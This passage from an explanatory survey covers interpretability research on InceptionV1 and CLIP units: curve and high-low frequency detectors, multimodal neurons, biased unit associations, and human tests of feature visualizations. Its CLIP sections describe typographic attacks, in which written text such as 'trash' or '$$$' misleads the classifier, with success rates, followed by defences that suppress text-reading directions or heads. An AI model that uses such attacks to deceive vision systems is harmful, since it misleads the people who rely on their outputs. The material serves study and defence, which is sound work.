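The researchers categorized units by looking at their feature visualizations, their dataset examples, and their connections to the layers before and after them. Some units later got their own article, while many others got only a few minutes of attention.

| Layer | Units | Some of the main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | edges at various angles, contrasts between two colours |
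| conv2d1 | 64 | edges regardless of which side is darker, colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 3a | 256 | high-low frequency detectors (15 units), curves, small circles and eyes, triangles |
| 3b | 480 | object boundaries, curves (10 units), spirals, parted fur, crude heads |

The first layer is the easiest to sort. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of its units belong to two families, edges and colour contrasts, leaving about ten others. Mixed3b has more than a dozen families and many units that were hard to sort. Some of these seem to be an early step towards detecting part of an animal but still respond to many other things, so neither a simple label like "curve" nor a specific one like "ear" fits.

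Olah's group described the families as ad hoc. They suspected that some were "real", but others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in, and they left open whether a different grouping would work better. They also compared their labels with those of Network Dissection, which automatically matches the places where a unit fires with objects that people have outlined in photographs. Network Dissection labelled many apparent curve and boundary detectors in 3b with objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. For example, it matched unit 372 with cats, while the researchers thought the unit detected whiskers pointing left. The researchers' label is more plausible, but it also relies on their expectations about what an early layer can do.

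### What a complete list shows

Many units are near-copies of each other. A dozen may detect the same thing at different angles or in different colours. Distill's index of the Circuits articles describes such "transformed copies" as something networks learn naturally.

The edge detectors of the first layer show why copies can be useful. They almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Suppose a dark-to-light edge gives one unit in a pair a sum of 3. A light-to-dark edge then gives it −3, which the network replaces with zero, so its output is the same as for a blank wall. The negated copy outputs 3 for the light-to-dark edge and 0 for the dark-to-light one. The next layer, conv2d1, detects edges regardless of which side is darker by adding the two outputs.

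Pairs also occur in deeper layers. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, then feed units that respond to heads facing either way. Readers shown only a single "dog head detector" would not see this structure.

Listing every unit made it possible to notice that the ten curve detectors in 3b leave two large gaps, and some smaller ones, in the range of orientations. Units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used a sparse autoencoder to recover more curve features in them.

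A complete list can also show where in a layer a family of units is. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* summarises a 2021 Circuits article, which found that all the curve-related units in layer 3b are in the branch that processes 5 by 5 patches. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 units. If the ten curve detectors were distributed at random among the layer's units, the chance of all ten being in that branch would be less than one in ten million.

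### High-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Feathers in sharp focus have a high frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its patch of the image has a high frequency and the other side has a low one.

Nobody was looking for high-low frequency detectors when Olah first noticed them. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the group found fifteen while going through the early layers systematically. They are easy to miss in a small sample. Someone who looked at five random units of 3a would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one, but only a 3% chance of seeing the two needed to suspect a family.

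Unit 3a:136 detects a change in spatial frequency, whether or not the change marks the edge of an object. Its top photographs include a hummingbird's head feathers and the latticework of a microphone, both in front of blurred backgrounds, so someone who saw only these could reasonably label it an "object boundary detector". But the unit also fires for the text of a watermark, and for the place where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

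To test this reading, Schubert and colleagues drew images with a different frequency on each side of a border, and varied the border's angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle.

Schubert and colleagues then found from the weights that 3a computes this by arranging general detectors for fine and coarse textures side by side. These detectors are in the previous layer, conv2d2. Another plausible design was for conv2d2 to already have units for frequency borders at particular angles, which 3a would only need to line up. Instead, the strongest inputs to all the high-low frequency detectors came from the same two clusters of conv2d2 units. One cluster seemed to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and the researchers confirmed this with drawn patterns of a single frequency.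 Only the spatial arrangement of the weights differed between detectors.

The two clusters have nearly opposite weights at each position, so a simplified formula for a detector's activation is

$$a \approx \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{p} s_p\,(H_p - L_p)\Big)$$

where $H_p$ and $L_p$ are the responses of the fine-texture and coarse-texture clusters at position $p$, $s_p$ is positive on one side of the patch and negative on the other, and $b$ is a constant. Take two positions, with $s = 1$ on the left, $s = -1$ on the right and $b = 0$. These are invented responses:

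| Image | Left: $H$, $L$ | Right: $H$, $L$ | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers left, blur right | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Feathers everywhere | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 − 3 | 0 |
| Blur left, feathers right | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | −2 − 3 | 0 |

The unit conv2d2:181 looked like a possible exception because it already responds to a contrast between two textures. If 3a:70 used it as a border detector, the weights from 181 to 3a:70 should form a positive stripe down the middle of the patch. Instead, they follow the pattern of the fine-texture cluster. The pictures of 181 suggest that 3a:70 does use it as a border detector, so settling the question required looking at the weights.

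High-low frequency detectors mainly help the next layer find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 units in 3b most strongly connected to them help detect boundaries of some sort. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345 combines high-low frequency detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It responds about equally whichever side has the finer texture, which makes sense because an object can be on either side of its boundary.

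### Curve detectors

When *Curve Detectors* was written, researchers disagreed about whether units track meaningful properties of images at all. Nick Cammarata and his co-authors chose to study curve detectors because they are only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and because curves are easy to draw. They say they understood the basics of these units at first glance. They expected to spend a week examining the family but spent months on it.

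Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly unit 3b:379 had responded to them. He sorted them into curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect versions of those curves, curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation, and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the good curves in the preferred orientation activated the unit most strongly.

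The weak responses of 3b:379 are harder to interpret. The unit fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activate it weakly had no curve according to the labels. The researchers therefore weighted each response by its strength. For example, if a unit fires at strength 1 on 99 images and at strength 50 on one, that one image is 1% of the firings but about a third of the total activation. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

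This leaves 45% for everything else, which is a lot for a unit with a one-word label. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and noise. When they visualized which units of 3a had made 3b:379 fire, subtle curves appeared in many of the supposedly unrelated images. Cammarata also admitted that after hundreds of curves he could no longer tell faint ones from afterimages. Their explanation is plausible but slightly circular, because it uses the network's own curve detectors to overrule the person checking them.

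The researchers also took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them. As that detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to fire. If 3b:379 had been responding to clocks, which are common among the photographs that activate it most, rotating the picture should have made little difference.

Some simple drawings of curves activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs, and colour made little difference. Tighter curves activated them over a wider range of orientations, as expected, since a tight arc contains more directions than a nearly straight one.

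To check whether the units simply respond to any shape with a suitable orientation, the researchers drew sharp angles and gradually rounded them into curves. The angles produced some response when one side lined up with the preferred curve, but the response grew as the corner became rounder. The experiments also revealed a weakness, in that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

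Curve detectors in 3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in 3a. Olah and colleagues found that the weights between two detectors with the same orientation form a small picture of the curve, with positive values along it and negative or near-zero values around it. In effect, the unit detects a short piece of curve at each point along the full curve. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same line. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation. The researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

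In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used this account to build a curve-detecting network, setting the weights by hand instead of training them. When tested on drawn curves, its units approximated the responses of InceptionV1's own curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations.

This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence, because a network built from an incomplete explanation of a unit would likely respond differently, even if the explanation sounded right. But Olah and colleagues accept that even all their tests together don't fully exclude a rare second trigger.

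The label "curve detector" also omits these units' response to small lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the researchers call "combing". They list several possible explanations, including the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but don't favor any of them. In the next layer, "curve" may be the wrong kind of label. Unit 4a:406 looks like a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles, but its photographs show that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers call this an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

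In both families, the tests supported the label that came from browsing, but they don't show that the other labels in the survey are equally reliable. The two families contain 25 of the 1,056 units, and the group picked curves partly because they were easy to test. The results also don't extend to units with several unrelated triggers or to features that the network spreads over many units. One layer after the car detector 4c:447, for example, dog units carry much of the information about cars.

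### The same units in other networks

Olah and colleagues had already seen high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet and a ResNet, and Schubert and colleagues also found them in InceptionV4. Each of these three networks had a family of the detectors that covered all orientations, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

The detectors' wiring also recurred in AlexNet, Inception v3 and ResNetV2-50, where their inputs again split into a fine-texture and a coarse-texture group. InceptionV1 passes the signal through a small number of channels just before 3a, which might have made the two groups look neater than they are, but the other networks have no such bottleneck at that point.

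The people who made these searches still knew what they were looking for. Better evidence comes from two neuroscientists who found similar units before the OpenAI group had published anything about theirs. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, tested whether AlexNet has units that prefer blur, as some neurons in macaque visual cortex do, by showing it 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. Under their strict criterion, a unit's average response at some intermediate level had to exceed every response to the sharpest and the blurriest shapes.

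Seven of the 256 units in the second layer passed Entezari and Bair's test, and one of these detected boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. They then realised that the test was badly suited to such units, because blurring a whole shape increases the response from one half of the patch and decreases it from the other, so the effects can cancel. They looked through the pictures of all 256 units instead, and judged that 36 were mainly boundary detectors of this kind and that another 16 were to a lesser degree.

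The count of 36 is a subjective judgement, and the way to check it would be to use drawings with a different blur on each side. But in this case, looking at every unit corrected a controlled experiment that was designed around a slightly wrong question, since experiments can only confirm or reject hypotheses someone has thought of.

### Similar cells in the mouse

Biologists already knew of curve-sensitive neurons in animals, so finding curve detectors in a network gave no new prediction about brains. High-low frequency detectors did offer one. Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex might contain units like theirs, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be discovered in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that such a discovery would be extremely strong evidence that different networks learn the same features.

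A probable match appeared in February 2026, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues). The team recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they then used a method close to feature visualization with a diversity term to make 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum predicted response. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, not far below the prediction.

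*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), a preprint by Ding and colleagues, reports that many of the neurons studied divide their patch of the image into two parts. One part responds to a fixed pattern, and the other to almost any crop of a certain texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred the higher frequency. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors, and they suggest that both help to find the boundaries of objects. According to the abstract, similar patterns also strongly activate certain units in artificial networks.

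High-low frequency detectors seem to respond to fine textures in general, but the similar mouse neurons are more selective. The response fell to 74% when the researchers replaced a neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs.

The evidence about boundaries is also less direct than the rest, because it comes from a trained model of the neurons rather than from the mice. Ding and colleagues filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of various frequencies and angles. Of 1,200 modelled neurons, 99% preferred an image with a boundary, and 39% preferred a boundary where only the frequency differed. Simulated versions of two classic types of visual neuron mostly preferred uniform stripes, so the procedure doesn't produce this preference automatically. Since the trained model is itself a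 convolutional network, showing the striped images to mice would be a valuable further test.

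## What did browsing CLIP find?

InceptionV1 was trained on photographs with one of 1,000 labels each, while CLIP was trained on images from the internet and their captions, which mention politicians, holidays, cities and moods as well as objects. Many of CLIP's units respond to such subjects, and many respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, give the score for an image $I$ and a text $t$ as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

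$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Training adjusts both networks so that an image scores higher with its own caption than with the captions of other images. A user can then classify a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and choosing the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody has to train the model on those classes.

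RN50x4, the version of CLIP in Microscope, has a convolutional image network like InceptionV1, so the same programs can make its catalogue pages. Gabriel Goh and his co-authors browsed the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They concentrated on RN50x4, which has about 2,560 units in that layer. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each unit most.

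### One subject as photograph, drawing and word

Unit 244 responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and Michael Petrov noticed it while looking at dataset examples. For comparison, the article shows an InceptionV1 unit that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

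The researchers called units like 244 multimodal, after human neurons that neuroscientists had described in 2005. One of those neurons responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Besides Spider-Man, unit 244 fires for real spiders, spider-themed icons, and other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films. A Barack Obama unit also fires weakly for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" unit also fires for breakfast. The researchers therefore compared these units to topics, and thought the term "concept neuron" might encourage people to read too much into them.

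To estimate how many units have a clear subject, they checked a sample of 50. They judged 38 interpretable (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%), nine polysemantic and three uninterpretable. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same pictures differently.

Some polysemantic units have odd links between their triggers. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which are alike only in spelling. The researchers called such units "conjoined" and suggested that a unit might first respond to the subjects' similar spelling and then to other images of them. They did not rule out coincidence, since a unit with many kinds of trigger has many chances for two of them to overlap.

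### Separating the responses of one unit

An ordinary feature visualization of a unit like 244 may mix a mask, a spider and some lettering, or show only one of them. The researchers developed faceted feature visualization to get a separate picture for each theme, such as faces, text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes or nature.

For the face theme, they first collected images of faces and trained a simple linear classifier to tell these from ordinary images, using activations from an early layer. They then optimized an image $x$ to maximize

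$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of early activations, $f$ is the rest of the network up to the chosen unit, and $w$ contains the classifier's weights. The first term is the unit's response. The second contains activation times gradient, which Building Blocks also uses to estimate attribution, and counts face-like activations only to the extent that they help the unit fire.

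Suppose two early activations are both 2, both count as face-like with a weight of 1, and have gradients of 3 and 0, so the second has no effect on the unit. A simpler objective that added $w^{\top} g(x)$ would reward both equally and could fill the picture with irrelevant parts of faces. The actual term also multiplies by the gradient, which gives 6 for the first and 0 for the second. The researchers found it produced much better pictures.

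The method can show only themes that someone has chosen in advance. It also pushes every picture towards its theme, so a face in the "face" picture isn't strong evidence that the unit responds to real faces.

Photographs are a better test of what a unit responds to. For a Donald Trump unit, the researchers sampled about 650 images from equal intervals of activation and labelled them without seeing the activations, as Cammarata had done for a curve detector. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker responses.

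Images about black and gay rights produced strongly negative values. The sample had only four such images, so the researchers took the top ten image-search results for each subject. Most of these gave values between −3 and −6 standard deviations. But the network sets negative values to zero, so its later layers can't use this difference.

This kind of labelling measures how many strongly activating images show the expected subject, but not how many images of the subject fail to activate the unit. Suppose 1,000 of a million images show Trump and 300 of those barely activate the unit. Those 300 would be among hundreds of thousands of images with activations near zero, so a sample of 50 from that interval would almost certainly contain none of them. The researchers partly addressed this by searching for photographs of particular people giving speeches and measuring the unit's response to them.

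Trump was the only person for whom researchers found a unit in every CLIP model. Other people with their own units include Jesus Christ and Hitler, but CLIP uses combinations of units to represent most of the people it can recognize.

### Regions, emotions and harmful associations

Region units respond to a place's name, buildings, clothing, wildlife and typical faces, and many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. In RN50x4, 64 units (2.5% of the layer) had only geographic words among their five most activating words. Many other units respond to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for Canada, so the researchers estimated that about 4% of the layer's units are region units, or up to 8% with a looser definition.

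Some of these units form a rough hierarchy, from the Northern Hemisphere down to the US West Coast. Every model had a unit for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which sometimes seemed to be part of a Europe unit. RN50x4 had three units for Africa, about 4% of its regional units, although Africa has about 15% of the world's population.

The researchers labelled more than 400 images for one of the three Africa units. Its strongest activations, the ones a catalogue page shows, came from flags, country names and other national symbols. But its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. The researchers called it the East Africa unit, although the word that activated it most was "Ghana", a country in West Africa. They acknowledged that they lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the three apart properly.

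OpenAI's post about the research, *Multimodal neurons*, lists three harmful associations by unit number. Unit 1895 links the Middle East with terrorism, unit 395 links immigration with Latin America, and unit 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

The association with terrorism also appeared across the whole layer. The researchers took the activation vector for an image of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 words. The vector for "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with that for "Muslims", higher than with any other word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, the vectors for "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both images showed black text on white.

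A unit with a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. For example, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* points out that a unit for hate speech might help match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. To find out what a unit does to the output, the researchers approximated the score as

$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

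where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the last layer's units and $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text vector. For a given sentence, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is then a list of weights, one for each image unit.

They applied this to sentences about feelings. CLIP has dozens of emotion units, including one for happiness that responds to smiles and to the word "joy", but English has many more words for emotions. CLIP seems to represent the rest as combinations of units. The combination for "jealous" includes a success unit and a grumpy unit, and the one for "bored" includes a relaxed unit and the grumpy unit. Some combinations are more worrying. The one for "accepted" includes an LGBT unit, the one for "confident" includes a unit for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" includes a unit for Asian culture.

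The researchers described their approximation as "somewhat extreme", so they tested its predictions. For each combination they published, they raised the activation of the most important unit while the network processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word went up. This is stronger evidence for the role of that unit than for the others in the combination. The test doesn't measure how often these associations lead to a wrong or offensive caption for a real photograph.

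### A written label that changes the answer

If a unit responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else should make CLIP more likely to report that object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and proposed the test. The researchers put false labels on household objects such as an apple, and CLIP's classifications often changed. They called this a typographic attack.

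For a larger test, they printed a short text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. An attack succeeded if the intended class became the model's top answer, and images that already got that answer without the text didn't count. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly. In one example, CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua had a probability of 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was added to the photograph, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

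The researchers chose some texts by looking through the catalogue for units that respond to particular writing. Finance unit 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so they used "$$$" to turn other objects into piggy banks. The attacks on "waste container" and "Siamese cat" came about in the same way. They found others, including "shark", "pizza" and "rifle", by trying all the short class names. These are results for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations:

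| Intended class | Text | Share of pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attack of all worked on 97% of images.

"Trash", "meow" and "$$$" are the best evidence that browsing was useful, because none is the name of the class. Like the baseball that Carter and colleagues found with an activation atlas, they are examples of using something seen in a catalogue to predict the model's errors. But they are also selected successes, as the atlas patches were. The shark attack also shows that someone who only suspected that CLIP could read might have found the weakness without looking at any units.

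Unlike an adversarial patch, which a program has to design, a typographic attack can be made with a pen. It is also easy to repeat on other models. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed objects next to handwritten sticky notes, producing 1,162 images with 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases. The models had to choose between the object and the written word. OpenAI's CLIP RN50, a smaller relative of RN50x4, was right for 97.76% of the images when the writing was covered up, but for only 36.61% when it was visible, which is worse than guessing.

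Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across 99 models of this general type. Versions of one architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with writing, depending on their training data. Two large chat models lost much less accuracy, about 3 points for GPT-4o (2024) and about 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025).

### The missing San Francisco unit

CLIP can often recognize that a photograph shows San Francisco, and can sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers expected a unit for the city, but wrote that they did not find one "despite our best efforts". Attribution also failed to break the city down into units with obvious meanings, such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP encodes San Francisco as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated form.

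A catalogue of units can miss a direction that is spread across many of them. Suppose CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 units. A photograph with a strength of 10 along that direction raises each unit by only 1. If those units reach 30 for the subjects that activate them most, none of their pages will show San Francisco among the top images. The catalogue can therefore show that CLIP has a unit for a subject, but the lack of one is weak evidence that CLIP can't recognize that subject.

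### How outsiders used the pages

A group of students used Microscope to study how units in the last layer of RN50 come to respond to particular subjects. Each of these 2,048 units adds two inputs. One comes from the last block of convolutions, and the other is a shortcut that carries forward the output of the same-numbered unit at the end of the previous block. The students wondered whether one input might supply, for example, the response to pictures of a person and the other the response to the person's written name.

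To find units for particular words, the researchers first gave the network an image of the word "Trump", but the unit that responded most strongly was one that responded to text in general. They then subtracted the response to the meaningless text "eeeeee", which left units that responded to more specific subjects. They repeated this for 10,000 common words and found units for Trump, Buddha and hats, much like those in RN50x4.

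One unit did combine a detector for the word "you" from the shortcut with a detector for bloody wounds from the block. To see how common such combinations were, the students downloaded Microscope's feature visualizations, ran them through the network, and measured how much of each unit's response came from the shortcut. In about 86% of units, the shortcut supplied over 90% of the response. They concluded that the last block adds a new subject to only a few units, and that most of the network's subjects are already present before it.

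This is probably roughly right, but the measurement is biased toward the shortcut. The "you" and wound unit clearly had a second input, yet the shortcut's share was 99.66%. The unit's feature visualization showed mostly the word "you", so the input for "you" accounted for almost all of the response. The students said they wanted to repeat the test with each unit's top 100 photographs.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) looked for multimodal units in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, without CLIP's joint training. The study connected GPT-J to an image network through a single linear layer. One unit responds to parts of images that contain water and makes words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely. Changing such units can remove a concept from the model's captions, which is more direct evidence of their role than a set of pictures that activate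 them.

### From single units to learned directions

Newer CLIP models mostly use vision transformers, and researchers often study them with sparse autoencoders, which can recover directions that no single unit represents. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30,000 directions on the final output of CLIP's image network. For one model, 17,455 of these directions fired often enough to analyse, and they had 5,363 distinct labels. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions, gave fewer than 500. But the top images for most of the learned directions had little in common, so many entries in this larger catalogue are hard to interpret.

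Dreyer and colleagues then automated part of the search for errors. Their program estimates how much each direction usually contributes to a class, and flags images where it contributes far more. People inspected the flagged directions and found over 220 problems. Some involved text in the image, and others came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from misleading correlations.

They applied a similar analysis to a CLIP model for skin lesions. A classifier trained on its output treated a reddish background as evidence against melanoma, and making the images redder cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Retraining the classifier while randomly varying the direction for redness reduced that drop from about 21 points to 5. This work goes further than the 2021 work on harmful associations because it both measures and reduces the effect on the model's answers.

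### Making CLIP ignore text

Joseph and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to defend against typographic attacks. They compared ordinary photographs with copies that had words added, and selected the directions that were more active on the copies, along with others that pointed in similar directions. This gave 495 of 49,152 directions, or about 1%. Setting these to zero improved accuracy on three sets of attacked photographs. The table also shows Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that puts a trained token before the class name:

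| Test set | Photographs | No defence | Directions removed | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 110 | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Disentangling | 180 | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. The improvement over the previous best that Joseph and colleagues report on PAINT amounts to about one photograph. The result on the Disentangling set is stronger. The two methods together did best there, which suggests that they correct partly different errors.

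They also compared the learned directions with the model's own units by forcing them to high activations one at a time. About a quarter of the units in one layer, and a similar proportion of the directions, could steer CLIP's output. Together, those units could steer it towards about 1% of a 5,000-word vocabulary, and those directions towards about 11%. The directions seem to reach more words because there are 64 times as many of them as units.

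Another approach blocks the text before it reaches the final representation. In a vision transformer, attention heads gather information from the image patches. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to patches with text, then switched off the highest-ranked ones as long as this helped against attacks and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. They never had to switch off more than about a tenth of the heads, and accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs rose by up to 22 points. The resulting models are less able to read, so they suit uses where being misled by a label is more dangerous than overlooking it.

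Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They learned a set of directions for each head and compared the images that activated each direction most. These images look alike when a direction responds to mallards, but when it responds to a piece of text they may show quite different things and share only the writing. Their method therefore automatically selects heads whose directions have unusually dissimilar top images, a pattern that a person might notice when browsing a catalogue.

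Redirecting these heads' attention away from the image patches raised average accuracy on the Disentangling set from 45.6% to 82.4% across five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix reached 67.8% and Dyslexify 63.7%. The redirection lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by one percentage point. Liu and colleagues did not test the method of Joseph and colleagues, who had used a different CLIP model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

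They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for an image without text. This weakened the protection, and accuracy on the Disentangling set fell to 76.8%, but it also reduced the average loss on ordinary photographs to 0.2 points. On the largest model, that loss fell from 2.9 points to 0.4.

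## How far can the pictures be trusted?

Most of people's labels for units are based mainly on pictures. Since 2020, several groups have measured how much people learn from the pictures by asking them to predict something about a unit that they haven't yet seen.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. For each unit of InceptionV1, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The references were either feature visualizations made with the 2017 method or real photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from near the top of the unit's activation range and one from near the bottom, and chose which would also activate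 it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

Ten people who knew about convolutional networks did this for 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no references. With photographs, they were more confident and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

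In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the 10 experts. Units that looked especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which somewhat eases the worry that published examples are cherry-picked.

The number of pictures mattered more. With one strongly activating image per unit, accuracy was about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The single large synthetic image at the top of many catalogue pages is therefore a fairly weak guide. This result supports the recommendation by defenders of feature visualization to show several varied examples, although extra photographs helped more than extra synthetic images.

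Photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage here, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is reasonable for most uses of a catalogue. But the experiment can't show which kind of picture is better for predicting responses to unusual images, such as a whale with a baseball pasted next to it.

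### Predicting the effect of covering something up

*Feature Visualization* argues for synthetic images mainly on the grounds that they separate what causes a unit to fire, such as a dog's eyes, from what merely accompanies the cause, such as the rest of the dog's face.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the picture. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. The test used 18 units from nine layers and five groups of 50 crowd workers, each with a different kind of reference image:

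| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | about 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People scored 60% without any information about the unit, probably because some squares hid obviously important things. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. People who saw the reference pictures scored about seven points higher than those who saw none, and about four points higher than this simple rule. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness can't explain much of the result.

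This is good evidence that synthetic images don't help people understand what causes a unit to activate any better than photographs do, at least for this kind of intervention. However, a square of fixed size is imprecise and may cover both the eye and much of the face. Accuracy also varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects.

The group that saw both photographs and synthetic images, as is usually advised, got no measurable benefit from the combination. But these participants still saw only nine images in total, so the experiment tested replacing some photographs with synthetic images rather than adding synthetic images to a full set of photographs.

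### Other models and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine models. Its main analysis uses about 76,000 responses that passed quality checks. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and photographs helped more than synthetic images for every model. Models with more parameters or more training data were no easier to interpret. None of the newer models did better than InceptionV1, but the differences were small.

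A slightly harder version of the task produced the more important result for catalogues. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, taking the stronger test image from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, that would be roughly the 500th strongest, which is still a very strong response. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people found easy in the original task often became hard.

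A unit's moderate responses might come from a second, unrelated trigger, in which case the reference images would be the wrong ones to study. The researchers thought this unlikely because the activations formed one smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, but two triggers can produce overlapping ranges of activation. Either way, someone who had seen only the top images would know little about what else makes the unit fire.

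### Pointing and naming

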